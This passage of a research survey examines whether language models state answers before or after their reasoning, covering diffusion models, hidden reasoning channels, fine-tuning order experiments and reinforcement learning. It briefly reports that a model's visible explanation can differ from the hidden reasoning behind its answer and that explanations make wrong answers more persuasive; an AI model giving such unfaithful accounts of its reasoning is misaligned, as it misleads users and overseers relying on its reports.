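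The researchers then forced LLaDA to fill in its blanks from left to right. Its answer-first accuracy dropped to 47.2%, so part of its advantage came from being able to settle on the answer late. LLaDA usually settled on the answer after about 10 of 256 steps for the easiest formula and after about 203 for the hardest. However, settling late isn't enough when a problem is too hard for the model, and LLaDA solved only one of the 109 hardest problems.

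Training history also matters. Dream, a diffusion model built from a left-to-right model, lost 46 points on GSM8K when it had to answer first, while LLaDA lost about 2. Dream may have inherited some of its dependence on order from the left-to-right model.

A diffusion model can also make the opposite error and finalize its answer early, even though the answer appears last on the page. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded the step at which each token became permanent. On competition mathematics, with room for 512 tokens, LLaDA finalized its answer before at least half of its reasoning in 73.9% of replies. Restricting the model to blanks near the left edge of the unfinished text raised accuracy by 8.1 points. With room for 1,024 tokens, the gain was only 0.4 points, because LLaDA already wrote most of its reasoning before finalizing its answer without the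 restriction.

Asking for reasoning didn't reliably help either. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of replies whose answer settled early from 15.9% to 24.5%, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.3%.

The best causal evidence comes from a test in which Yeom and colleagues changed the timing of a single token. On 640 four-option questions, they kept the answer blank until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they held back one reasoning token for as long. LLaDA's accuracy was 90.0% with the answer delayed and 87.5% with the reasoning token delayed. For Dream, the figures were 69.7% and 55.8%. Since the prompt, the model and the length of the delay were the same, the difference must come from when the answer was fixed. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary replies, because reserving a slot for the answer made the models fill it unusually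 early.

### When the answer stops changing

A left-to-right model's answer may be predictable long before the model writes it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. This produces a series of answers, A₀, A₁, … Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. The point of interest is the last change between neighbouring answers, after which the answer stays the same.

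For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote on average about 760 more tokens of reasoning after the last change. Both averages vary widely between tasks. The figures below exclude temporary changes, where the answer changes back within a sentence or two.

| Task | Queries whose answer changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 33% | 867 |
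| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 76% | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 37% | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 1% | 856 |

Reasoning almost never changed the model's choice of tool, but in mathematics it changed the answer in about three quarters of cases. The figure of 760 also ignores the flips, and counting every change lowers the average over the four tasks to about 550.

The evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim that models "decide early". Reasoning that doesn't change the answer may still check it, and nobody can tell in advance which checks will find no errors. Datta and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a small classifier predicted that the answer wouldn't change. This saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%, but saving 1,000 tokens on mathematics lowered accuracy by about 4%.

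Difficulty seems to account for much of the variation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer partway through the reasoning. They also had a second language model read the text so far and judge whether it indicated an answer. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes predicted the answer well from the start, long before the second model could identify it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, both the probes and the second model improved more gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at nearly the same rate. The written reasoning appears to have helped the models reach their answers on these harder questions.

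Other results fit this pattern. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of school mathematics problems and found that the answer was rarely available early but built up over the steps. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), models solving puzzles with several valid solutions settled on one gradually, with a jump when they first tried a candidate. By contrast, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. When they altered the activations to push the model toward the opposite choice, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

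Models don't always choose an action early, though. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that can act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted its decision hardly better than the text alone did. By the end, the probes were almost perfect, but they may only have been detecting what the model had just written.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe placed just before the model mentions an option may be detecting the upcoming mention rather than the final answer. Even a probe that detects the final answer doesn't show when the model committed to it. Forcing the model to answer is a more direct test, but it puts the model in a situation that never arises in its normal reasoning.

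### Reasoning in a separate channel

Reasoning models avoid the conflict between the two orders by writing their reasoning and their reply separately. OpenAI's guide to its open gpt-oss models describes special markers that divide the output into an "analysis" channel for the chain of thought and a "final" channel for the reply to the user. In the guide's example, a user asks for 2 + 2. The model writes in the analysis channel that this is simple arithmetic and that it should provide the answer, and the final channel contains only "2 + 2 = 4."

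The hidden reasoning is ordinary text. The essay *what is reasoning* explains that the model produces it before the answer, in the same response, and that other software then sends it to a separate stream. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show this reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal a developer's instructions.

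With z for the hidden reasoning, the probability of the full output is

p(z | q) × p(a | q, z) × p(r | q, z, a)

The visible reply is answer-first because a comes before r, but the answer still draws on z, the reasoning in the analysis channel. A model asked whether 1,001 is prime can try dividing by 7 in that channel and then open its reply with "No. It is 7 × 11 × 13." A high answer-first rate was therefore a warning sign in the models of 2023 but isn't necessarily one in a reasoning model. To interpret the rate, researchers also need to know whether the model reasoned before replying and for how long. The gpt-oss models, for example, have three levels of reasoning effort, with medium as the default.

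Developers have adjusted their guidance to match. On OpenAI's podcast, a speaker discussing the Model Spec said that models should think through hard problems before answering. Hidden reasoning lets a model do that and still give the direct reply that the Model Spec prefers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update to the Model Spec removed outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models", though the notes don't identify the removed passages.

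It's harder to say how often current chatbots put the conclusion first in what users see. The 2026 experiments described above either impose an order or examine the reasoning itself, so they don't update the 95.67% and 98.40% that Zhang and colleagues measured.

### What each order offers the reader

The main argument for putting the answer first is that it saves the reader time. Readers can stop after the first sentence, or read on if they doubt the answer. Yu and colleagues mention the Minto pyramid, a rule for business writing that puts conclusions before arguments to make the text easier to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec applies this to questions with a clear answer. For "Should tall people be allowed to play sports?", it prefers the reply "Yes, of course they should!" and treats calling the question complex as a violation. On contested moral questions, the model should generally set out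 the considerations without taking a side, so there may be no conclusion to put first.

Developers also sometimes require replies in a fixed format, with a field for the answer followed by a field for the explanation. For a model without hidden reasoning, this has the same effect as telling it to answer first. Swapping the two fields lets the model reason before it answers, and the program can still show the user the answer first.

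Reasoning first is better for a student who wants to attempt each step before seeing the result. It is also safer on hard problems when the model has no hidden channel to reason in before it answers. Readers might find it easier to judge the steps before they know the conclusion, although none of the experiments here tested that.

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing whether it comes before or after the answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with help from a model. They were more likely to submit the model's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation, only 17.2% of participants' answers were correct, fewer than when it gave none. The experiment did not vary the explanation's position, but it suggests that the false factorisations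 in the 2023 replies would have made a wrong "No" more convincing.

Hidden reasoning doesn't remove this risk, because the explanation a user sees is written after the reasoning that led to the answer, and the two can differ. Asking the model afterwards how it reached the answer may not help, because OpenAI tells developers in its guide to drop the old analysis from the conversation once the model has given its final reply. The model then has to construct a new explanation from the visible conversation alone.

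## Training examples with the answer before or after the explanation

Researchers can fine-tune copies of one model on the same examples, putting the answer before the explanation for some copies and after it for others. They can then measure which order each copy uses in its own replies, and which training order leads to more correct answers. Most of the experiments measure only correctness.

### The order the model learns to use

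On questions like those in its training examples, a fine-tuned model follows the examples' order of answer and explanation so reliably that researchers rarely measure how often it does. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained some copies of a model on explanations before the label (the answer to be chosen, such as the topic of a text) and others on explanations after it. They tested each copy only in the order it was trained on because, they argued, the answer-first copies would always start with the label and the explanation-first copies might be unable to.

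Models can copy the explanations in their training data very literally. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) replaced most of the words in some explanations with a mask symbol and put these explanations before the answer. Models trained on these examples wrote long strings of mask symbols, often until they reached the length limit.

Developers may also choose an order for reasons other than accuracy. *BashCoder-R1* (2026) describes a model that writes command-line scripts. Its training examples always put a plan before the code so that people can use the plan to audit the script.

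None of these experiments reports how often a fine-tuned model puts the answer first on unrelated questions, so they don't show whether its general default has changed. If training text works as a mixture of sources, the change should be strongest on questions that resemble the new examples.

### Better scores with the explanation last

Wadhwa and colleagues studied why small models improve when they train on explanations from a larger one. They gave the larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer and had it write an explanation. They then trained GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, which each have about 2 billion parameters or fewer, on three multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (physical comparisons, such as which surface has more friction).

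| Training examples | GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA | Average over three models and three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.11% | 64.9% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.20% | 69.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.92% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.56% | 32.7% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.56% | 72.0% |

Putting the answer first gave better scores in all nine combinations of model and test, by 0.55 to 9.00 points. The smallest gaps could be due to chance, but the same order would be unlikely to do better all nine times by chance alone.

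The odder result is that shuffling the words of an explanation ruins it when it comes before the answer but makes almost no difference when it comes after. With q for the question, a for the answer and r for the explanation, training on answer-first examples increases

log p(a | q) + log p(r | q, a)

The model answers before it writes any explanation, so only the first term, for the answer, directly affects the test score. But both terms depend on the same network, so learning to predict the explanation also changes how the network processes the question. For example, one question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could probably throw a baseball faster. Words such as "strength" and "throw" in the explanation give much the same hint in any order.

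During the test, a reasoning-first model writes an explanation and then bases its answer on it. If it was trained on scrambled explanations, the explanation it writes is scrambled too. On QuaRel, which has two options per question, all three reasoning-first models trained this way scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, and Gemma-2B scored 20.52%. Many of their replies probably contained no usable answer.

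Wadhwa and colleagues say they haven't fully worked out the mechanism, but two further tests support this account. In the first, they kept only the 15 tokens of each explanation that most influenced the answer, out of an average of 36. When these tokens came after the answer, GPT-2 scored 71.30% on CommonsenseQA, about the same as with full explanations. In the second, they used 15 words similar in meaning to the answer, and GPT-2 scored 63.81%, barely better than with no explanation. To help, the words apparently have to connect the question to the answer.

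The comparison between the two orders is flawed because at least some of the "explanation first" examples state the answer before any reason. One of the printed explanations begins "The answer is B because". A model trained on such examples learns to answer first and then repeat its answer at the end.

### Explanations written for a known answer

An explanation may reveal the answer even when it doesn't state it so openly. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from a person's medical history whether they would develop dementia within five years. The model that wrote the explanations saw both the history and the true outcome.

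The score in the table is the probability that the trained model gives a higher risk to a random person who develops dementia than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The explanations were identical whether they came before or after the answer.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Explanation, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
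| Label, then explanation | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Bad explanations don't seem to be the cause. A clinical expert rated a sample of the explanations highly, and when the researchers added five worked examples with similar explanations to the prompts of models they hadn't fine-tuned, the average score rose from 0.552 to 0.648.

Su and colleagues suggest that the problem is a mismatch between training and use. In training, the label follows an explanation whose writer knew the outcome, but in use the model has to write the explanation without knowing the outcome and then base its prediction on it. A history of diabetes and high blood pressure can support a plausible explanation for dementia whether or not the person develops it. On 853 people, the best reasoning-first model gave 86 false alarms and the best label-only model gave 26.

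Wadhwa et al. and Shi et al. also showed the correct answer to the model that wrote their explanations. Their results therefore favour answer-first training for explanations written with the answer already known, and may not hold for reasoning used to find the answer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that a preprint by Lee et al. found that training on reasoning written to reach a known answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points on the hardest problems.

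### Multiplication and proofs

For proofs and long calculations, *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training* (An, Imani and colleagues, 2024) recommends the opposite order, in which everything that helps to derive a step comes before it, so that the model can use it.

They tested this on products of two four-digit numbers, with a million training problems. The steps were the same in every version, but the order differed:

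- **Forward:** the steps in order, then the answer.
- **Reversed:** the steps in reverse order, then the answer.
- **Answer-first:** the answer, then the steps in reverse order.

The answer-first versions of Gemma-2B, Llama-2-7B, and a copy of Gemma-2B trained from scratch got none of the test problems right. The copy trained from scratch is important because pretraining on a lot of text in forward order might be the only reason a pretrained model does better with forward steps.

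The forward models did far better than the reversed and answer-first models. The answer-first version differs from the forward version in both the position of the answer and the order of the steps. The reversed and answer-first versions differ only in the position of the answer, and the reversed models solved only a small number of problems. Moving the answer to the front therefore made a difference, but reversing the steps caused most of the drop in performance.

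An and colleagues also think that a bad order makes models try to learn connections that don't exist. The first step of a multiplication splits up a number, for example 2345 = 2×1000 + 3×100 + 4×10 + 5×1, and depends only on the question. With forward examples, the pretrained models learned this step almost perfectly within 2,500 training steps. The answer-first models took longer, apparently because they first tried to predict the split from the answer and the later steps of the calculation, which came before it in their examples.

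A bad order can also affect later training. After 50,000 training steps on reversed examples, Gemma-2B learned from forward examples more slowly than a copy that had not been trained on the reversed ones.

In a second task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 20,000 short logic proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When only the proof steps had to be right, the model trained on forward proofs did 20% better than the one trained on backward proofs. The paper's abstract gives the gap in proof success as 11%. These proofs have no separate answer, so they test only the order of the steps.

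### Does the task explain the disagreement?

The task probably explains much of the difference. A model can often choose between a nerd and a bodybuilder in one step, but multiplying two four-digit numbers requires intermediate results, which a model that answers first hasn't written yet.

The rule proposed by An and colleagues can also explain both results. The product depends on the steps of the calculation, so the steps should come first, but an explanation written for a known answer depends on that answer, so it should come after the answer. This fits Su and colleagues' account of their dementia experiment.

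It's still unclear how much of the difference between the two experiments' results is due to the task and how much to the origin of the explanations, because the commonsense experiment used explanations written after the answers were known, while the multiplication experiment used real derivations. A better test would train models on commonsense questions with explanations from a model that had not seen the answers.

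Results for computer code fit this pattern less well. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation* (ICML 2025), Liu, Li and colleagues trained models on the same material with the reasoning either before or after the code. Putting the code first improved performance by a relative 9.86%, which would raise a model's success rate from 50% of problems to about 55%. In a summary for general readers, they add that the usual order, with reasoning first, didn't significantly improve the code.

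A program is much longer than a multiple-choice answer, and a model can work out later lines from the earlier ones as it writes, so the code may partly serve as a chain of thought. This could explain why reasoning doesn't help more when it comes before the code, even though programming requires planning. Liu and colleagues' main result doesn't test this explanation.

### Larger models, images and video

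The clearest evidence on size comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained Qwen1.5 models on five Chinese-language tasks, including identifying a text's topic and the writer's stance. The scores are averages over all five.

| Training examples | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Explanation, then label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
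| Label, then explanation | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |

The advantage of putting the label first shrinks from 6.84 points to 2.85 as the models grow, but the larger models also make fewer errors to begin with. If the scores are percentages correct, label-first training made 18% fewer errors than reasoning-first training in the smallest model and 22% fewer in each of the other two, so reasoning first didn't catch up by that measure.

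Before fine-tuning, the effect of reasoning first depended on model size. Asking the 32-billion-parameter model to reason first raised its average score from 78.44 to 80.28, while the smallest model gained nothing.

Training with either kind of explanation did worse here than training on labels alone, unlike in the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the length of the explanations. Ordinary training averages the prediction error over all tokens, so if a label has 2 tokens and its explanation has 98, the label contributes only 2% of the average. When they trained on labels and explanations as separate tasks, each with its own error score, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 91.78, slightly above the label-only result.

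In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about size, that only larger vision-language models can reliably reason before answering. However, the two models they tested, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, both have about 7 billion parameters, so Qwen's better performance must come from something other than size, such as training.

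Their fine-tuning also mixed both orders in one training set, so it shows that a model can learn both and switch between them when prompted, but not which order teaches better. After this training, the order mattered less. On recognizing that an image contradicts a sentence, Qwen scored 79.2 with reasoning first and 52.1 with the answer first before training, and 87.4 and 88.4 after. On 70 hard questions about images, the trained Qwen model still did better with reasoning first, by 77.1% to 75.7%, but that is a difference of one question.

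Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on roughly 900 questions about film clips. It scored 36.34% when trained on answers alone and 38.34% when a short explanation followed each answer. When the explanations came first, it did worse and tended to choose the last option, though the researchers give no score for this version. They suspect small models can't manage reasoning before an answer, but they didn't run the same comparison on a larger model.

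Their scores also warrant some caution. When they chose the training questions by difficulty, adding explanations raised the overall score and the score in each of the five question categories by exactly 1.50 points, and separate measurements would rarely agree so closely.

Order doesn't always matter. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a paper on training video generators, includes an experiment with yes/no answers and explanations. Over three matched pairs of runs, the average was 55.31 with the explanation first and 55.44 with the answer first, a difference well within chance. Training on answers alone gave 53.30, so the explanations helped about equally in either position.

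### Large general models

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) ran the closest test on large general models in *Post-Reasoning*, using ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They first asked the models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. They also fine-tuned the models on about 3,500 mathematics problems with a justification after each answer, and counted only the justification in the training error. The fine-tuned models beat plain direct answering in 91.11% of the combinations of model and test.

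The training never directly rewarded correct answers, so the improvement supports the idea that learning to explain can improve answers given before the explanation. But much of the gain came from prompting the model to justify its answer. On AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, Llama-3.3-70B scored 20.30% when answering directly, 26.94% when told to justify its answer afterwards, and 27.68% after the extra training. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model that will have to justify its answer prepares the justification while producing the answer.

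The gain doesn't make reasoning before the answer unnecessary. The trained Llama model scored 36.01% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while ChatGPT had scored about 75% in 2023 when it worked through the steps first. The experiment also included no copies of the model trained on reasoning-first examples, so it can't show which order teaches a large model better.

Explanations written to justify a known answer are probably safer placed after the answer in large models' training examples too, and calculations probably still need their steps first. The evidence for the broader claim that answer-first examples teach better is much weaker and comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks. Reasoning models also learn largely from traces that they write before they have an answer, which avoids the mismatch in the dementia experiment.

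In these experiments that trained separate copies of a model in each order, the largest model had 32 billion parameters, and its tasks were narrow. No published experiment seems to have trained two copies of a large general chatbot on the same broad set of examples, one with the answer before the explanation and one with it after, and then counted how often each copy answers first on new kinds of question.

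## Which stage of training supplies the form of an answer

Fine-tuning on answer-first examples makes a model answer first on similar questions. But a chatbot goes through several stages of training, and any of them could produce its habits. Most researchers who study this defend one of three claims.

The selection claim is that pretraining supplies the forms and later stages only choose among them. Part of the argument is mathematical. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning for drifting away from the starting model. The ideal result of training with this penalty is

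p_new(reply | prompt) ∝ p_start(reply | prompt) × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies each starting probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a reply that starts at zero stays at zero. Removing the penalty doesn't remove the limit, because reinforcement learning scores only replies that the model itself produces, and a form that never turns up never earns a reward. *Neural Thickets* (2026) notes that many researchers see such training as reweighting behaviour that the pretrained model already has.

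Another claim is that a small fine-tuning set is enough to determine the form of a model's answers. If a model can already write in a thousand forms, picking one takes only about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Teaching it a form it has never seen would take far more. This claim is compatible with selection, because the fine-tuning examples may work by selecting a form the model can already write.

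The creation claim is that reinforcement learning produces forms that no earlier data contained. A reward for right answers doesn't depend on resemblance to any text, so if a model happens on an unusual method that succeeds more often, training can strengthen it, and later variations can build on it. The formula also rules out less than it seems to, because language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero.

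### One format out of several

It's hard to tell what later training selects from without knowing what the model read in pretraining. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore trained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training text was mathematical, and it included up to three sets of problems whose solutions had recognisable formats:

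- **Function code (TinyGSM):** a Python function that always has the same name and ends by returning the result.
- **Tagged code (OpenMathInstruct1):** Python code between special tags, followed by the answer.
- **Prose (OpenMathInstruct2):** a solution in ordinary language that ends with the answer in a box.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. A program classified the replies by searching for the function's name or the tags and counted everything else as prose.

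The small model trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to function code within one pass through the training problems (one epoch), and its accuracy rose fastest in that period. By the end of training, though, it could solve slightly fewer problems at least once in 64 tries, which suggests that it had lost some useful variety in its answers.

Reinforcement learning can make a format dominant even if it wasn't the most common at the start. Another small model had trained on the function code and four copies of the tagged code. Before reinforcement learning, 62% of its replies used tagged code and 28% used function code, but it too moved to function code within an epoch.

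An invented example shows how this can happen. Say 20% of tagged-code replies and 40% of function-code replies are right, and each round of training makes a format's new share proportional to its old share times its accuracy. The ratio of function code to tagged code starts at 28:62 and doubles every round. It passes 1:1 in the second round, and after five rounds function code makes up about 94% of the two formats' combined total.

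This account doesn't always hold. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the tagged code in pretraining, from four copies to eight, the model started with similar proportions of each format, and function code was again more accurate. But reinforcement learning now moved the model to tagged code. The model ended up less accurate than the four-copy model, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. The extra copies must have changed something besides the starting proportions, but the experiment doesn't identify what.

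Model size also changed the outcome.

| Solutions in pretraining | 150 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All three formats | Function code | Prose |
| Function code and prose | Function code | Prose |
| Function code and 4 copies of tagged code | Function code | Tagged code |
| Function code and 8 copies of tagged code | Tagged code | Not reported |

The larger model trained on all three formats moved to prose, even though prose was its least common format at the start and function code was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems correctly in ordinary language, while small ones depend on the simpler code. In most of the small models' runs, the format that started out most accurate did become dominant. The results therefore support selection, but they don't provide a reliable way to predict which format a given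 model will end up with.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can preserve some variety. When the researchers made it ten times stronger than usual, the small model trained on all three formats still gave some replies in prose and reached about the same accuracy. Removing their usual weak penalty made little difference.

The training method also matters. With GRPO, which scores each reply relative to other replies to the same prompt, the model moved entirely to function code even under the stronger penalty. The researchers also repeatedly fine-tuned the original model on correct answers sampled from its latest version. This produced only a mild shift towards one format, perhaps because each round restarted from the original model.

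### Different forms for different questions

Zhao's models mostly ended up using one format for every problem, whereas a chatbot's default format varies with the kind of question. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to match its format to the question.

They used two kinds of arithmetic puzzles. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations, and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting number. The researchers replaced digits with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums.

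One study fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,048 solutions that worked forwards through the operations, backwards from the end, or in a random mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning then used longer problems.

| Fine-tuning solutions | Accuracy on 2–5 steps, before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on 6–9 steps, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
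| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The copy trained on both directions at first chose a direction at random. After reinforcement learning, it worked forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. The other copies had only one direction to use and never got better at the kind of problem that direction didn't suit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy appear in any run.

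They also changed the mix of problems. When 90% of the problems in reinforcement learning were evaluation problems, the model worked forwards in about 90% of its replies. A habit can become more common during training just because the training questions call for it more often. This could also explain a rise in a model's answer-first rate during reinforcement learning.

The two directions came from fine-tuning examples, so this experiment shows selection from earlier data without showing that pretraining has to be the source.

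### How few examples are enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the others themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the replies had a uniform style. Many of the replies they wrote acknowledged the question before answering it.

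Human raters found LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users.

Even smaller sets had visible effects. LIMA failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns when its training set had no example conversations, and in 1 of 46 after the researchers added 30. Adding six examples with complicated layouts, such as a product page with set headings, helped the model follow other layouts it hadn't seen, including a marketing plan, though the researchers tried this on only a few prompts.

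The hypothesis makes one claim about form and another about ability. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested them separately in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on mathematics solutions that broke each problem into smaller questions, answered those, and then gave the final answer. Beyond 100 examples, the models' format improved little, but their reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Since the solutions put reasoning before the final answer, this suggests that about 100 examples can teach a model to use that order on one kind of problem.

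Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their replies, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. Preference tests like the one in the original LIMA experiment may therefore reward a chatbot's manner even when its answers are wrong, which makes them poor evidence of ability. Still, the model learned that manner from very few examples.

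Fine-tuning may need so few examples because it changes little of a reply. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that both ranked the same token first at most positions. The differences were mainly in stylistic words, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and they mattered most near the start of a reply. The opening often determines whether the answer or the reasoning comes first, so changing a few tokens there could reverse their order.

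*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gives an example of such a reversal. The researchers isolated the part of later training that a change to the model's output layer can reproduce, and added only that part to the base model. The base model had answered directly and sometimes wrongly, but with the addition it opened with "To find" and worked through the problem step by step. The paper describes this change as typical but doesn't report how often the order reversed.

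A newer test measures the amount of information that adapting a model takes. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as

C(T at level δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a compressed prompt, some training examples or a small change to the weights. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. A program that small is far too short to teach a model to read and solve word problems, so it must have drawn on abilities the model already had.

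Reaching a model's best score took a much longer program. For the pretrained Olmo 3 7B, the shortest one Vergara-Browne and colleagues found was about 5 million bits long. After the later stages of training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. The researchers conclude that later training makes existing abilities much easier to reach, but the later stages included training problems from GSM8K, which could explain part of the change.

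Given these results, the claim about small fine-tuning sets is convincing for form but much weaker for ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction in theory, arguing that control of format and style can often be a behaviour that the base model already produces and later training only stabilises.

### New steps from reinforcement learning

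The best evidence for the creation claim comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, in which Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed an artificial language that let them check every step. The language has rules for replacing a string of letters with a single letter, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". In pretraining, the model saw only steps that applied one rule at a time, in either direction.

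During reinforcement learning, the model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter. It received a reward for reaching the right letter with steps in the required layout, even if the steps were invalid. It could write at most 256 tokens, too few to apply one rule at a time on the harder problems.

After about 5,000 rounds of training, the model increasingly combined rules. For example, it would turn "bae" directly into "a", skipping the intermediate "bc". By about round 12,500, it used these combinations more often than single rules. Later it learned to apply rules to separate parts of a string at the same time.

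The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 tries. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful replies worked less well because those replies often contained invalid shortcuts that happened to lead to the right letter, and the model learned to copy them. Reinforcement learning also used the failed replies, where invalid shortcuts were more common, so the model learned to avoid them.

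Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. So reinforcement learning can do more than choose among complete solutions the model already writes. But in the artificial language, the new steps kept the layout the model had learned in pretraining, because the reward required it. The token limit also made the old steps fail on hard problems, which put strong pressure on the model to find shorter ones. That pressure is absent when a model can already answer an ordinary question correctly in a familiar form.

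Results from chess are more mixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly made the models more likely to choose correct moves they already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves the models had almost never chosen, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves. The models learned to write continuations before the move from the fine-tuning examples, and reinforcement learning changed which moves they chose.

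In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning selects existing solutions or creates new ones depends on what the starting model can do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, it may discover the combination during reinforcement learning. If it lacks some of the skills, it probably needs other training first.

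But having the skills isn't always enough for reinforcement learning to work. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions could reliably do every part of a task but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. Adding a modest number of examples that combined the parts made reinforcement learning work.

### Where "wait" comes from

Reasoning models often write "wait" before rechecking a step. The word became several times more common while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, and some people took this as a sign that the model had learned to reconsider. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training histories of open models by counting it in the models' solutions to competition mathematics problems.

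One study examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that almost never wrote "wait". The median gain in accuracy was 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 cases the models still never or almost never used the word. Among 14 models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, whose base models did not use the word, 13 began using it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, often began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

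| Model and training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, reinforcement learning from a base without "wait" | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8% → 91.4% |
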